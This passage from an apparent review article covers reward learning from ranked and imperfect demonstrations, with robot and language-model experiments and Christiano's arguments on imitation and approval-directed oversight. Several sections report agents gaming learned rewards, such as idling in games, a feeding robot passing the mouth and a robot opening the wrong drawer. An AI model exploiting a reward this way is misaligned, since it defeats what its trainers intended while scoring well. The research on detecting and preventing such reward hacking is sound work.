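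Another language model judged the original model's conversations better than the agent's in 84.7% of comparisons when the agent's divergence from the original model was limited to 10, and in 88.7% when the limit was 20. A divergence of 10 corresponds to making a behavior about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so the agent had probably moved farther from human behavior than from the original model's imitation of it.

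The first attempt used a fixed penalty, which is what companies usually use. The penalty became negligible once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to remain significant stopped the agent from learning at all.

The theorem is most relevant to unfamiliar situations, which a T-REX agent can't avoid if it plays much better than its demonstrations. The clone's predictions are unreliable in those situations, but the penalty still penalizes the agent for departing from them.

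Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the clone with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the demonstrator assigns to it. If one model gives an action zero probability, the agent can't take it. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator in practice, so the proposal is untested.

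### Ranking what the agent does

A person can also look at the optimized agent's behavior and add it to the ranking. Brown and colleagues tried this in the two games where their bounds had been most misleading. In Breakout, they ranked one game played by the high-scoring agent above the 12 demonstrations and one played by the idle policy below them, then sampled the rewards again. The high-scoring agent's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding part of one game played by the idle policy to the ranking lowered that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2.

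One or two judgments were enough because they concerned exactly the behavior in question. In Breakout, a person could see what to check because the high-scoring agent had a high average but a very low bound. The bound was no help in Seaquest, where somebody had to suspect idling.

These tests show only that the ratings of known policies improved. The researchers don't report training a new agent on the corrected rewards, and such an agent might have found another exploit. Similar repeated comparisons did not fix the problem in the reaching, feeding and scratching robots described earlier, so collecting new rankings does not reliably work.

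Another option is to judge an agent's individual steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language model agents with approval feedback and ignored outcomes beyond a short horizon. Their agents avoided multi-step reward hacking because training never reinforced a step for its later consequences.

### Testing a reward before optimizing it

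Training an agent on a learned reward can reveal that the reward is wrong, but it takes a lot of compute, and the result can be misleading if the training goes badly. EPIC and its more general successor, STARC, avoid this training by comparing the learned reward directly with the true reward, which must therefore be known.

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of a candidate reward that uses only pairs of better and worse trajectories. The test clones the policy behind the worse trajectories, then improves the clone in small steps toward the policy behind the better ones, which produces a series of policies in a known order of quality. It then runs each policy, adds up the candidate reward and checks whether the totals put the policies in the same order. The score, called PPAC, is a rank correlation, with 1 for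 perfect agreement and −1 for the reverse order.

The evaluation covered five rewards, including two with a bonus for an unrelated second goal, such as keeping the HalfCheetah robot at a certain height. In the DoorKey task, an agent in a grid world has to fetch a key and open a door. The pairwise check measures only whether the reward favors the better trajectories overall, and it gave the same scores on both tasks. The noise test replaces the series of improving policies with a cloned policy run at several noise levels, as in D-REX.

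| Candidate reward | Pairwise check | Noise, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | Noise, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| True reward in an equivalent form | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
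| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The pairwise check gave a perfect score to a reward with a large, distracting bonus. This fits the earlier finding that a reward can predict held-out rankings almost perfectly and still produce a poor policy. The noise test separated the rewards fairly well on HalfCheetah but not on DoorKey, where it rated a flawed reward above the true one. PPAC ranked the rewards correctly on both tasks. The random reward's −0.93 on HalfCheetah is hard to interpret, though, because an uninformative reward should score near zero.

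Wang and colleagues designed the flawed rewards by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how well PPAC would detect errors in a reward learned from a ranking. The method also assumes that the better trajectories come from an optimal expert, which T-REX users don't have. With imperfect demonstrations, the method could at most test whether a reward rises as performance improves up to the demonstrator's level.

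Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is meaningful only for the kind of behavior the trajectories cover. For the robot whose distance and leg speed were equal in every demonstration, policies ranging from the worst attempt to the best would probably keep the two equal, so the leg-speed reward would get a perfect score. Adding policies unlike the demonstrations, such as an idle player, would make the test harder to pass, but could expose only exploits that someone has already thought of.

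## Does the method work on physical robots and language models?

In most experiments so far, a game or simulator supplied a true score, which researchers used to rank the demonstrations, choose the best training run or check the result. No such score exists for a robot tidying a table or a language model writing an email, so the ranking has to come from another source, and someone has to judge whether the agent did better than its demonstrations.

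With SSRR, a robot arm learned a table-tennis stroke that sent the ball faster than the demonstrated strokes did. Later robot work has turned to longer tasks and to rewards that cover many tasks.

### Boats playing capture-the-flag

Crowley and colleagues designed SPLASH, which builds on D-REX, for long games against an opponent. In their version of capture-the-flag, each team's two boats try to grab the other team's flag and carry it home before an opponent tags them.

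People played 50 simulated games against a standard computer opponent and won 47. Instead of steering, they chose among seven ready-made behaviors, such as guarding the flag or retreating. A policy trained to imitate these choices won 99 of 100 games against the same opponent, while one trained to imitate the underlying steering commands won 2.

After adding noise to these choices and filtering the pairs by game score, as described earlier, SPLASH changes how the network learns from the remaining pairs:

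- The network compares whole games, sampled once every 40 time steps, because a snippet of attacking and a snippet of defending are hard to compare.
- The end of a won game has to score higher than the start of a game, and the end of a lost game has to score lower.
- The training loss penalizes abrupt changes in reward between sampled moments.

The rule about wins and losses addresses a flaw in D-REX, which, like T-REX, favors later snippets. If two noisy games both end in defeat, D-REX may label the end of the less noisy game, after the opponents have scored, as better than the start of the noisier one, before anyone has scored.

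Crowley and colleagues trained SPLASH and D-REX on runs of the same clone with at least 50% noise, and removed runs that scored above 2 from SPLASH's training data. They then tested the rewards on runs with less noise and higher scores. SPLASH's predicted returns stayed much closer to the true scores than D-REX's. During a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the agent's team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's fluctuated without a clear pattern.

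In the physical test, on the Charles River in Boston, the boats played three games against the computer opponent. They lost one 2–1, won one 2–1 and tied one 2–2. Crowley and colleagues take this as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks, but the boats were running the clone. The paper reports no agent trained on SPLASH's reward, either in the simulator or on the river. The experiments therefore can't show whether the reward would produce better play than the demonstrations, or whether an agent would exploit it.

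### Ordering the frames of one successful attempt

Many recent methods for learning robot rewards rank video frames by time. In a video of someone completing a task, later frames are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. A 100-frame video therefore gives 4,950 ranked pairs without anyone having to judge them.

Ordering frames by time gives different information from ranking whole attempts. Suppose a robot picks up a cup but knocks over a glass at frame 40. Time order places frame 41 above frame 39, so a network may learn to score a fallen glass above an upright one. A ranking by quality could place the whole attempt below one that left the glass standing, which would teach the network to score the upright glass higher. Time order therefore suits good demonstrations rather than the poor ones T-REX was designed for.

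*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and always move toward the goal. It trains a network on pairs of frames from the same video, using the ranking loss that T-REX applies to trajectories. The paper warns that an agent trained with the network's score as its only reward will exploit that score in unfamiliar states. In a simulated maze, the network gave high scores to places that no demonstration had visited, and moving toward higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal.

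Their remedy is to add a discriminator like GAIL's. The combined reward is

r̂(*s*) = log *p*(*s*) + α [log *D*(*s*) − log(1 − *D*(*s*))],

where *p*(*s*) is the network's estimate that state *s* is further along than the start, *D*(*s*) is the discriminator's estimate that *s* came from the expert, and α sets the weight of the discriminator. The agent earns most by making progress through states that resemble the expert's.

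Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with GAIL on six tasks using a physical robot arm. They measured distance from the goal, steps needed to learn the task and the share of objects left behind. Both methods learned to reach and to push an object. Rank2Reward also learned to push around an obstacle, open a drawer and draw, which GAIL failed to learn. In a sweeping task, Rank2Reward left no objects unswept, while GAIL left 60%. Rank2Reward needed less than two hours of practice even for the harder tasks. The results don't include the demonstrators' own performance, so they don't show that Rank2Reward outperformed the demonstrations.

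*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how much of a successful video has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The network also needs examples of failure, which *ReWiND* creates by playing part of a video backward. If a robot grasps a cup and the video then rewinds, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the network learns to lower its prediction.

Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND on a physical robot with two arms. An hour of practice raised its average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With a competing reward, trained to score later frames above earlier ones, the rate rose from 8% to 10%. However, a human also gave the robot a bonus whenever it succeeded. In simulation, training on the success bonus alone left the success rate near zero, so the learned reward probably mattered on the robot too.

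The demonstrations were assumed to be successful, so the robot's 68% improves on its starting policy, not on the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any reward hacking. The supervisor's bonus may have helped prevent it, because the robot couldn't earn that bonus just by appearing to make progress.

### Adding comparisons between attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict progress within successful attempts and to judge which of two attempts does the task better. The training data include over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people.

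The comparisons need no new human judgments. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of a different task, and a normal video above a partly reversed copy. Existing scores rank some of the other attempts. Liang and colleagues give the network the same number of frames from each attempt so it can't use length as a sign of quality.

The table shows how changes to ReWiND and Robometer affected two measures on new videos: the correlation between predicted reward and time in successful attempts, and how well the reward ranks attempts of different quality. The two papers used different tests and statistics, so the numbers are comparable only within each method.

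| Reward | Agreement with time | Agreement with quality |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND, with the position of every frame as an input | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| ReWiND, without reversed video | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Robometer, progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding comparisons and failures doubled Robometer's agreement with quality but hardly changed its agreement with time. Giving ReWiND the position of every frame improved its agreement with time but worsened its agreement with quality, probably because the network learned to predict a rising reward whatever the video showed.

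On a physical arm, Robometer's reward raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes of practice. Another reward model, RoboReward, raised it to 55%. With 20 trials each, that is 17 successes against 11, so chance could explain some of the gap. On a two-stage task, the success rates were 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. These results again show improvement over the starting policy, not over the best demonstration.

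Liang and colleagues found reward hacking with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Training then reinforced those actions.

### When people judge the robot

People watching a robot may care about things that a progress score misses. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models, including ReWiND, with human scores for recordings of real robots. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model and the human evaluator gave the higher score to the same attempt. The scores matched in this way on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Random guessing would match on 50%.

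In one recording, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while ReWiND's reward kept rising. Reversing videos of successful demonstrations doesn't produce examples of such failures.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ReWiND. Tian and colleagues trained it on a large public dataset, but its designers also use a few demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. In the designers' tests, its agreement with quality fell from 0.82 to 0.18 without those demonstrations.

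### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Robometer's comparisons did not prevent reward hacking either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer, rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the robot on the simulator's measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Both rates also rose in three runs with a reward based on Robometer's progress predictions.

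Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

When one success and one failure were picked at random from the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This fell to 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high despite this weakness because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

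The reweighting formula from the earlier examples explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing, with learned rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Optimizing with β = 2 changes the shares to about 30%, 25% and 45%. The wrong-drawer attempts only have to score higher than the attempts they replace to become more common, not higher than the successes.

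In the corrected version of Robometer, the simulator redraws each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and Robometer scores it again. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing. This correction needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene and a way to tell which objects the instruction refers to.

*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains agents using the order of frames in expert videos, and suggests that rewards learned this way may help avoid reward hacking because nobody has to design them by hand. But the drawer experiment shows that a reward learned from video can still be exploited. A different group, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), ran a broader test in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, covering 27 reward models and 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select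 or filter them. Moment by moment, however, their scores tracked how far an attempt had run more closely than whether the task's conditions held. This mismatch matters more for training than for selection, because an agent in training can search for behavior that exploits it.

### Ranking human text above a model's own

A language model can produce the lower-ranked examples itself. The standard way to train it on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioral cloning applied to text. If the fine-tuned model still writes worse answers than those in its training data, researchers can pair each answer in the data with the model's own answer and rank the model's answer lower.

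Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use this idea in a method called SPIN:

1. Start with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.
2. Have it answer the prompts in the training data.
3. Pair each of its answers with the answer in the data, and train a new version of the model to prefer the latter.
4. Repeat with answers from the new version.

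SPIN needs no separate reward network. The reward for an answer depends on how much more probable the new version of the model makes it than the previous version did, so learning the reward and updating the model are the same step. A KL penalty limits how far each version moves from the last.

With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a model's average on a public set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset gave no lasting improvement and sometimes lowered the scores. The results don't include scores for the answers in the dataset, so they can't show whether the model surpassed those answers. The evaluation also didn't test for reward hacking.

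Some of the answers in the training data may not have been written by people. Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human-annotated, but one of their examples begins, "I don't have access to current data", which sounds like a chatbot. The ranking assumes that the answer in the data is better, regardless of who or what wrote it.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model to one person's writing with fewer than ten examples. Its method, DITTO, begins with brief supervised fine-tuning. It then ranks the person's text above the current model's, and the current model's above text from earlier versions, with the oldest last. Of the training pairs, 70% compare the person's text with the current model's, 20% compare it with an earlier version's, and 10% compare two versions of the model.

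That last 10% resembles the T-REX experiment that ranked a learner's attempts by when it made them. It assumes the model improves with each round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did, but they don't guarantee it.

In a user study of DITTO, 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4 to produce training examples. DITTO's win rate in the user evaluation was 12 percentage points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning and 23.9 points higher than that of a model given the examples in its prompt. In a separate test on the work of individual authors, its win rate was 20.2 points higher than SPIN's, though SPIN was designed for thousands of examples. These figures show that DITTO imitated people better than the alternatives did, but they don't show that it wrote better emails than those people had, and they don't measure reward hacking.

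### Can the model surpass the text it learns from?

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the answers in the data. At that point, any given answer is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected half of a pair, so the model can learn nothing more from the pairs. A model that optimizes the objective perfectly therefore matches the demonstrator, as in Ho and Ermon's result for inverse reinforcement learning.

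Shaikh and colleagues claim more for DITTO. They adapt the D-REX theorem to show that the model is certain to beat the demonstrations if

*J*(π\*) − *r*(*D*) > α KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π₀).

Here *r*(*D*) is the average true reward of the demonstrations, π̂ is the trained model and π₀ is the model it started from. *J* is a policy's expected reward minus α times its KL divergence from π₀, and π\* is the policy with the highest *J*.

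This condition gives no independent reason to expect an improvement. For any model π̂, a standard identity gives

expected reward of π̂ = *J*(π\*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) + α KL(π̂ ‖ π₀).

Substituting this into the condition reduces it to the statement that π̂'s expected reward is greater than *r*(*D*), which is the conclusion. Shaikh and colleagues also define the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no model can beat the demonstrator on average.

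Training on these pairs can still move a model past the human text for a while. Suppose a person writes emails of about 100 words and the model's first drafts have 200. The pairs fit both a preference for shorter emails and a preference for emails of about 100 words. If the model learns the first, it may start writing 50-word emails. T-REX would freeze that reward and keep optimizing it. SPIN and DITTO instead collect the 50-word emails and rank them below the person's, which pushes the model back toward 100 words.

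Updating the pairs this way protects against some reward hacking, because an exploit becomes a rejected example in the next round. But real improvements become rejected examples too. If the person would have preferred the 50-word email to their own, the ranking can't reflect that.

People could instead compare the model's answers with one another, so that an answer better than anything they had written could rank first. But this takes more effort. Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO learned from about a tenth as many examples as a method that asked people for such comparisons.

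## How much of imitation's tie to human behavior survives?

SPIN and DITTO keep a language model close to human text by always ranking that text first. T-REX and D-REX let an agent move much further from its demonstrations. Whether the agent still has a tie to people depends on what the tie consists of, and it could be any of these:

- People supply the information. The agent learns what the task is from human behavior or human judgments.
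- The agent stays within human behavior. It does only what people do in the same situation.
- People have judged what the agent does. Someone has seen this kind of behavior and decided whether it is good.

An agent's behavior can be learned from people, done before by people, or judged by people, and one of these can be true without the others. Suppose a delivery robot learns from couriers' routes, ranked by speed, and then takes a shortcut through a garden. No courier drove through a garden, and nobody has judged whether that is acceptable. If a courier instead watches the robot try a new alley and approves, a person has judged the behavior even though nobody had done it before.

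| Method | Do people supply the information? | Does the agent stay within human behavior? | Have people judged what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Yes, through recorded actions | Mostly, in familiar states | No |
| T-REX | Yes, through demonstrations and a ranking | No | Only the ranked attempts |
| D-REX | Yes, through demonstrations | No | No |
| Continuing human approval | Yes, through judgments | No | Yes, where people check |

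A clone's actions can be unlike anything a person would do once a mistake has taken it outside the recorded states.

T-REX is deliberately not limited to human behavior, so that it can outperform its demonstrators. The same is true of D-REX, which replaces human judgment of results with an assumption about noise.

With continuing approval, people judge the agent's new behavior throughout training, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent may do things that no person can do, but people see samples of that behavior.

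The table describes what these methods would keep if people took part, which in most of the experiments they did not.

### Why people might want an agent to leave human behavior behind

Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper on learning from human preferences, wrote a series of blog posts that discussed imitation. One of them, *Against mimicry*, also available on the explanatory website Arbital, considers an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such an agent is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in a simple and robust way.

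Christiano thinks the idea has a serious flaw, because a machine usually can't match human behavior exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly.

The person would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly but successfully, yet by many natural measures the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person fails 5% of the time and never stacks slowly. The KL divergence from the person is therefore ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that stacks slowly.

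A ranking can express this preference. If a person ranks standing towers above collapsed ones, a reward network could learn to score a standing tower highly, and the robot could then earn that reward at its own speed. Christiano likewise regards maximization as the sensible fallback, whether the agent maximizes an inferred reward or a rater's score for its actions, and considers it the only response researchers understand well. But maximization has its own problems, so he also thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation.

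People can also fail to carry out their own intentions. Brown and colleagues point out in the D-REX paper that someone who does a task well may struggle to demonstrate it by moving a robot's arm or controlling it remotely. Others lack the precision or timing for the task, or have a physical impairment. Suppose a person with a hand tremor teaches a robot to pour water. A robot that copied the demonstrations would learn to spill some of it. If the person ranks the attempts by how little water was spilled, the ranking conveys the intention better than any single attempt does.

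Poor attempts are also useful in a ranking because, as Brown and colleagues argue in the T-REX paper, ranked demonstrations of varying quality help an agent learn what not to do as well as what to do. Plain imitation copies a spill like any other example, whereas a ranking can teach the agent to avoid it. The agent can learn this way only about the kinds of failure that someone recorded and ranked.

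### The HalfCheetah gait

The best evidence that a T-REX agent can keep some of its demonstrator's style comes from HalfCheetah, where an agent trained on crawling demonstrations learned to crawl faster. Brown and colleagues report that with the somewhat better stage 2 demonstrations, the agent kept a gait like the best demonstration's and partly stabilized it.

The resemblance could have come through the learned reward, which may favor postures that were common in the better attempts.

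Another possible explanation is that the T-REX agent crawled simply because crawling is easy to find with PPO, the algorithm used to train both it and the demonstrator. Demonstrations from a person or a different algorithm would help to separate the two explanations. Brown and colleagues also judged the resemblance from images of the robot rather than measuring it.

Even if the gait did come from the reward, the method doesn't require an agent to keep its demonstrator's style. The Q\*bert agent relied on a trick that no demonstration contained, and the spinning Reacher arm moved unlike any of its demonstrations.

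### What a fixed reward cannot object to

A T-REX agent is most useful when it outperforms every demonstration, but nobody has judged its behavior at that level. A person watching the feeding robot would have objected as soon as the spoon passed the mouth, but the learned reward was no longer being updated and kept rising.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, another of Christiano's posts, describes an alternative. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nobody has to decide in advance how to handle every situation, because the agent responds to unforeseen events in the way it expects the overseer to approve of most. By contrast, an agent with a wrong fixed goal might never correct the mistake.

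Christiano also expects approval to fail more gently. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent would probably act half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of the overseer's values, and people would soon notice.

This argument concerns a design that the experiments with human comparisons did not test. The agents in those experiments maximized the total of a learned reward over time, so they could accept a low score now for a higher one later. An approval-directed agent considers only the rating of its next action, although the overseer may consider distant consequences when rating it. The approval-trained language models of Farquhar and colleagues are closer to this design.

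Ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If driving onto a collapsing bridge is instead rated −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9.

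A T-REX ranking can have the same problem, because it can place a collapse below a slow detour without showing how much worse the collapse is.

### Can people judge behavior they don't understand?

An approval-directed agent acts only when an action looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, it would play moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano suggests giving the overseer more time, powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight. An approval-directed agent could also help oversee a more capable successor.

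*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* doubts that such remedies will work. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposal for building increasingly capable overseers with the help of earlier AI systems.) In the post's example, an AI that is inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned imitation of today's supervisor could not evaluate this plan, because today's supervisor does not know what the phrase means.

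The overseer could reject every plan they don't understand. That would be cautious, but it would also rule out plans that work for reasons nobody has discovered yet.

The overseer may also rate some actions highly by mistake, and an agent that maximizes approval might find those actions. Christiano proposes applying approval to the agent's internal reasoning as well, so that it never searches for such mistakes unless the overseer approves of the search. He thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behavior arising inside it.

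T-REX avoids the overseer's limits because its network can score any state, whether or not a person understands how the agent reached it. But for unfamiliar behavior, the score depends on how the network generalizes, not on a person's opinion of that behavior.

A separate argument for the safety of imitation is that no person has ever taken control of all humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would pose an extinction risk, and explain why they think each one fails.

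Their conclusion concerns supervised learning from human behavior, so it doesn't carry over to T-REX or D-REX, which optimize a reward. Cohen and colleagues found with their silent teacher that an optimizing agent can stay fairly close to an imitator and still behave in ways a person rarely would.

### Giving the demonstrator better tools

A learner can outperform unaided people without maximizing a learned reward if it imitates demonstrations better than theirs. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which Christiano describes as direct imitation that reproduces every quirk the features can measure. He argues, contrary to a common view, that imitation can scale beyond human ability because demonstrators can use AI systems. For example, a person might direct an assistant that handles basic movements, and a second system could learn from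 what the two do together.

The improvement then depends on how well the assisted person performs. Christiano thinks that performance could far exceed unaided human ability, but he calls it a big open question whether the approach can make full use of what AI systems can do.

Christiano thinks the main problem is that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal in another way. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the agent can't learn to do so. A classifier trained to recognize human play may rely on the star, and an agent that keeps trying to collect it may end up with very few points. Christiano proposes that the person stop collecting stars and look for a high-scoring way to play that the agent can copy, so that the agent is still imitating something a person has done.

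### Averaging out mistakes

An imitator of several people can outperform all of them if they make different mistakes. Researchers call this transcendence. Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and otherwise choose at random among ten moves. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10).

A clone trained on all the players' games gives the best move a probability of 40% in every position and each of the other nine moves about 6.7%. It plays no better than the players if it samples from these probabilities, but it plays the best move every time if it always picks the most probable one.

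Less extreme versions of this rule lower the sampling temperature *T*, which means raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 0.5, the clone in the example plays the best move 80% of the time. The agent needs no reward, and it favors only moves that people often made in that position.

The gain disappears when players share a mistake. If two of the three players always make the same wrong move, the clone gives it a probability of 67%, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 80%. Even when mistakes are independent, lowering the temperature can at best make the clone always play the most common move. Always taking the most probable action can also leave an agent stuck, as happened to the D-REX clones.

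### Beating each demonstration on every measure

Another approach uses several measures of quality, such as speed and smoothness, and aims to do at least as well as each demonstration on all of them. Subdominance minimization turns this aim into a training objective. For each demonstration, it adds up the agent's shortfalls:

Σₖ max(0, 1 − αₖ[*f*ₖ(agent) − *f*ₖ(demonstration)]).

Here *f*ₖ is an attempt's score on measure *k*, where higher is better, and αₖ sets the scale. A measure adds nothing to the total once the agent leads by 1/αₖ.

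In the earlier example, the robot's three attempts had equal distance and leg speed, with values of 1, 2 and 3. A designer who doesn't know which measure matters might include both, with each αₖ set to 1. Behavior B, which moves the legs at a speed of 12 without going anywhere, would then have a shortfall of 4 against the best attempt. Behavior A, with a distance of 10 and a leg speed of 3, would have a shortfall of 1. A robot that reaches 4 on both measures would have no shortfall against any attempt.

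With fixed scales, a robot that has reached 4 on both measures gains nothing from moving its legs faster, whereas a T-REX reward can keep rising. Fixed scales therefore remove much of the incentive to push a measure to an extreme. They also limit the improvement training seeks to a set margin over the best demonstration on each measure. If one demonstration is very fast and another very smooth, the agent may be unable to match both and have to compromise.

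Like Syed and Schapire's method, the approach assumes that someone can list the measures and knows which direction is better for each. It doesn't protect anything missing from the list. Shah and colleagues' imitation method builds on this idea. Most versions of it did worse than the average human player at landing a spacecraft.

### Giving more weight to skilled demonstrators

If some demonstrators are better than others, a learner can try to identify the better ones and imitate them more closely. *Imitating the Imperfect* does this with LEOS-IL, which learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. The method assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same optimal policy with the same suboptimal one. A demonstrator's skill is the share of their recorded actions that comes from the optimal policy.

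The method alternates between estimating these shares and estimating the probability that each state-action pair is optimal. An expert then checks five pairs, though in one test a single check worked about as well.

The experiments used six artificial demonstrators, whose skill ranged from 10% to 90% in the wide test and from 5% to 15% in the low test. The table compares LEOS-IL with behavioral cloning and with ILEED, an earlier method that estimates demonstrators' skill while learning to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. The figures are average returns, taken over five training runs for each of the three methods.

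| Task and test | Average of the data | Behavioral cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Optimal policy in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wide | 4,016 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah, wide | 9,989 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, wide | 191 | 21 | 17 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d, wide | 3,097 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 5,639 |
| Ant, low | 1,816 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
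| HalfCheetah, low | 5,222 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, low | 71 | 28 | 34 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d, low | 1,063 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL beat the average of the data in seven of the eight cases but never matched the optimal policy that had supplied the good actions. ILEED scored below the average every time, but its scores depended heavily on when training stopped. Using the best saved policy from each run, chosen by true return, raised ILEED's average on Swimmer in the wide test from 17 to 345.

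The tests suited LEOS-IL because the researchers built the data by mixing two policies, exactly as the method assumes, whereas real people make different kinds of mistakes from one another. They also set the share of the data the method treats as optimal to the true share, which was 10% in the low test. On Ant, raising this setting to 20% cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while lowering it to 5% made little difference, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

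LEOS-IL still trains its agent to maximize a learned score, but it keeps retraining the scoring network as the agent learns. It uses the agent's own behavior as examples of suboptimal play, which should lower the score of an exploit. Once the agent becomes good, however, this trains the network to score good behavior as bad. The method therefore stops relabeling the demonstrations when the labels settle. On Ant in the low test, the return was 3,316 without any relabeling and 1,018 when relabeling never stopped.

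Constant retraining does not remove the risk of over-optimization. An agent can sometimes score higher by repeating a few high-scoring actions than by doing the whole task as the optimal policy would. The paper's proof that maximizing the score recovers the optimal policy assumes that such repetition does not score higher.

*Imitating the Imperfect* doesn't test T-REX or D-REX, and its method, LEOS-IL, has a different aim from theirs. LEOS-IL looks for the best behavior already in the data, so even its low test needed one action in ten to come from a fully trained policy. The T-REX agent that learned from crawling demonstrations had no actions from such a policy in its data.
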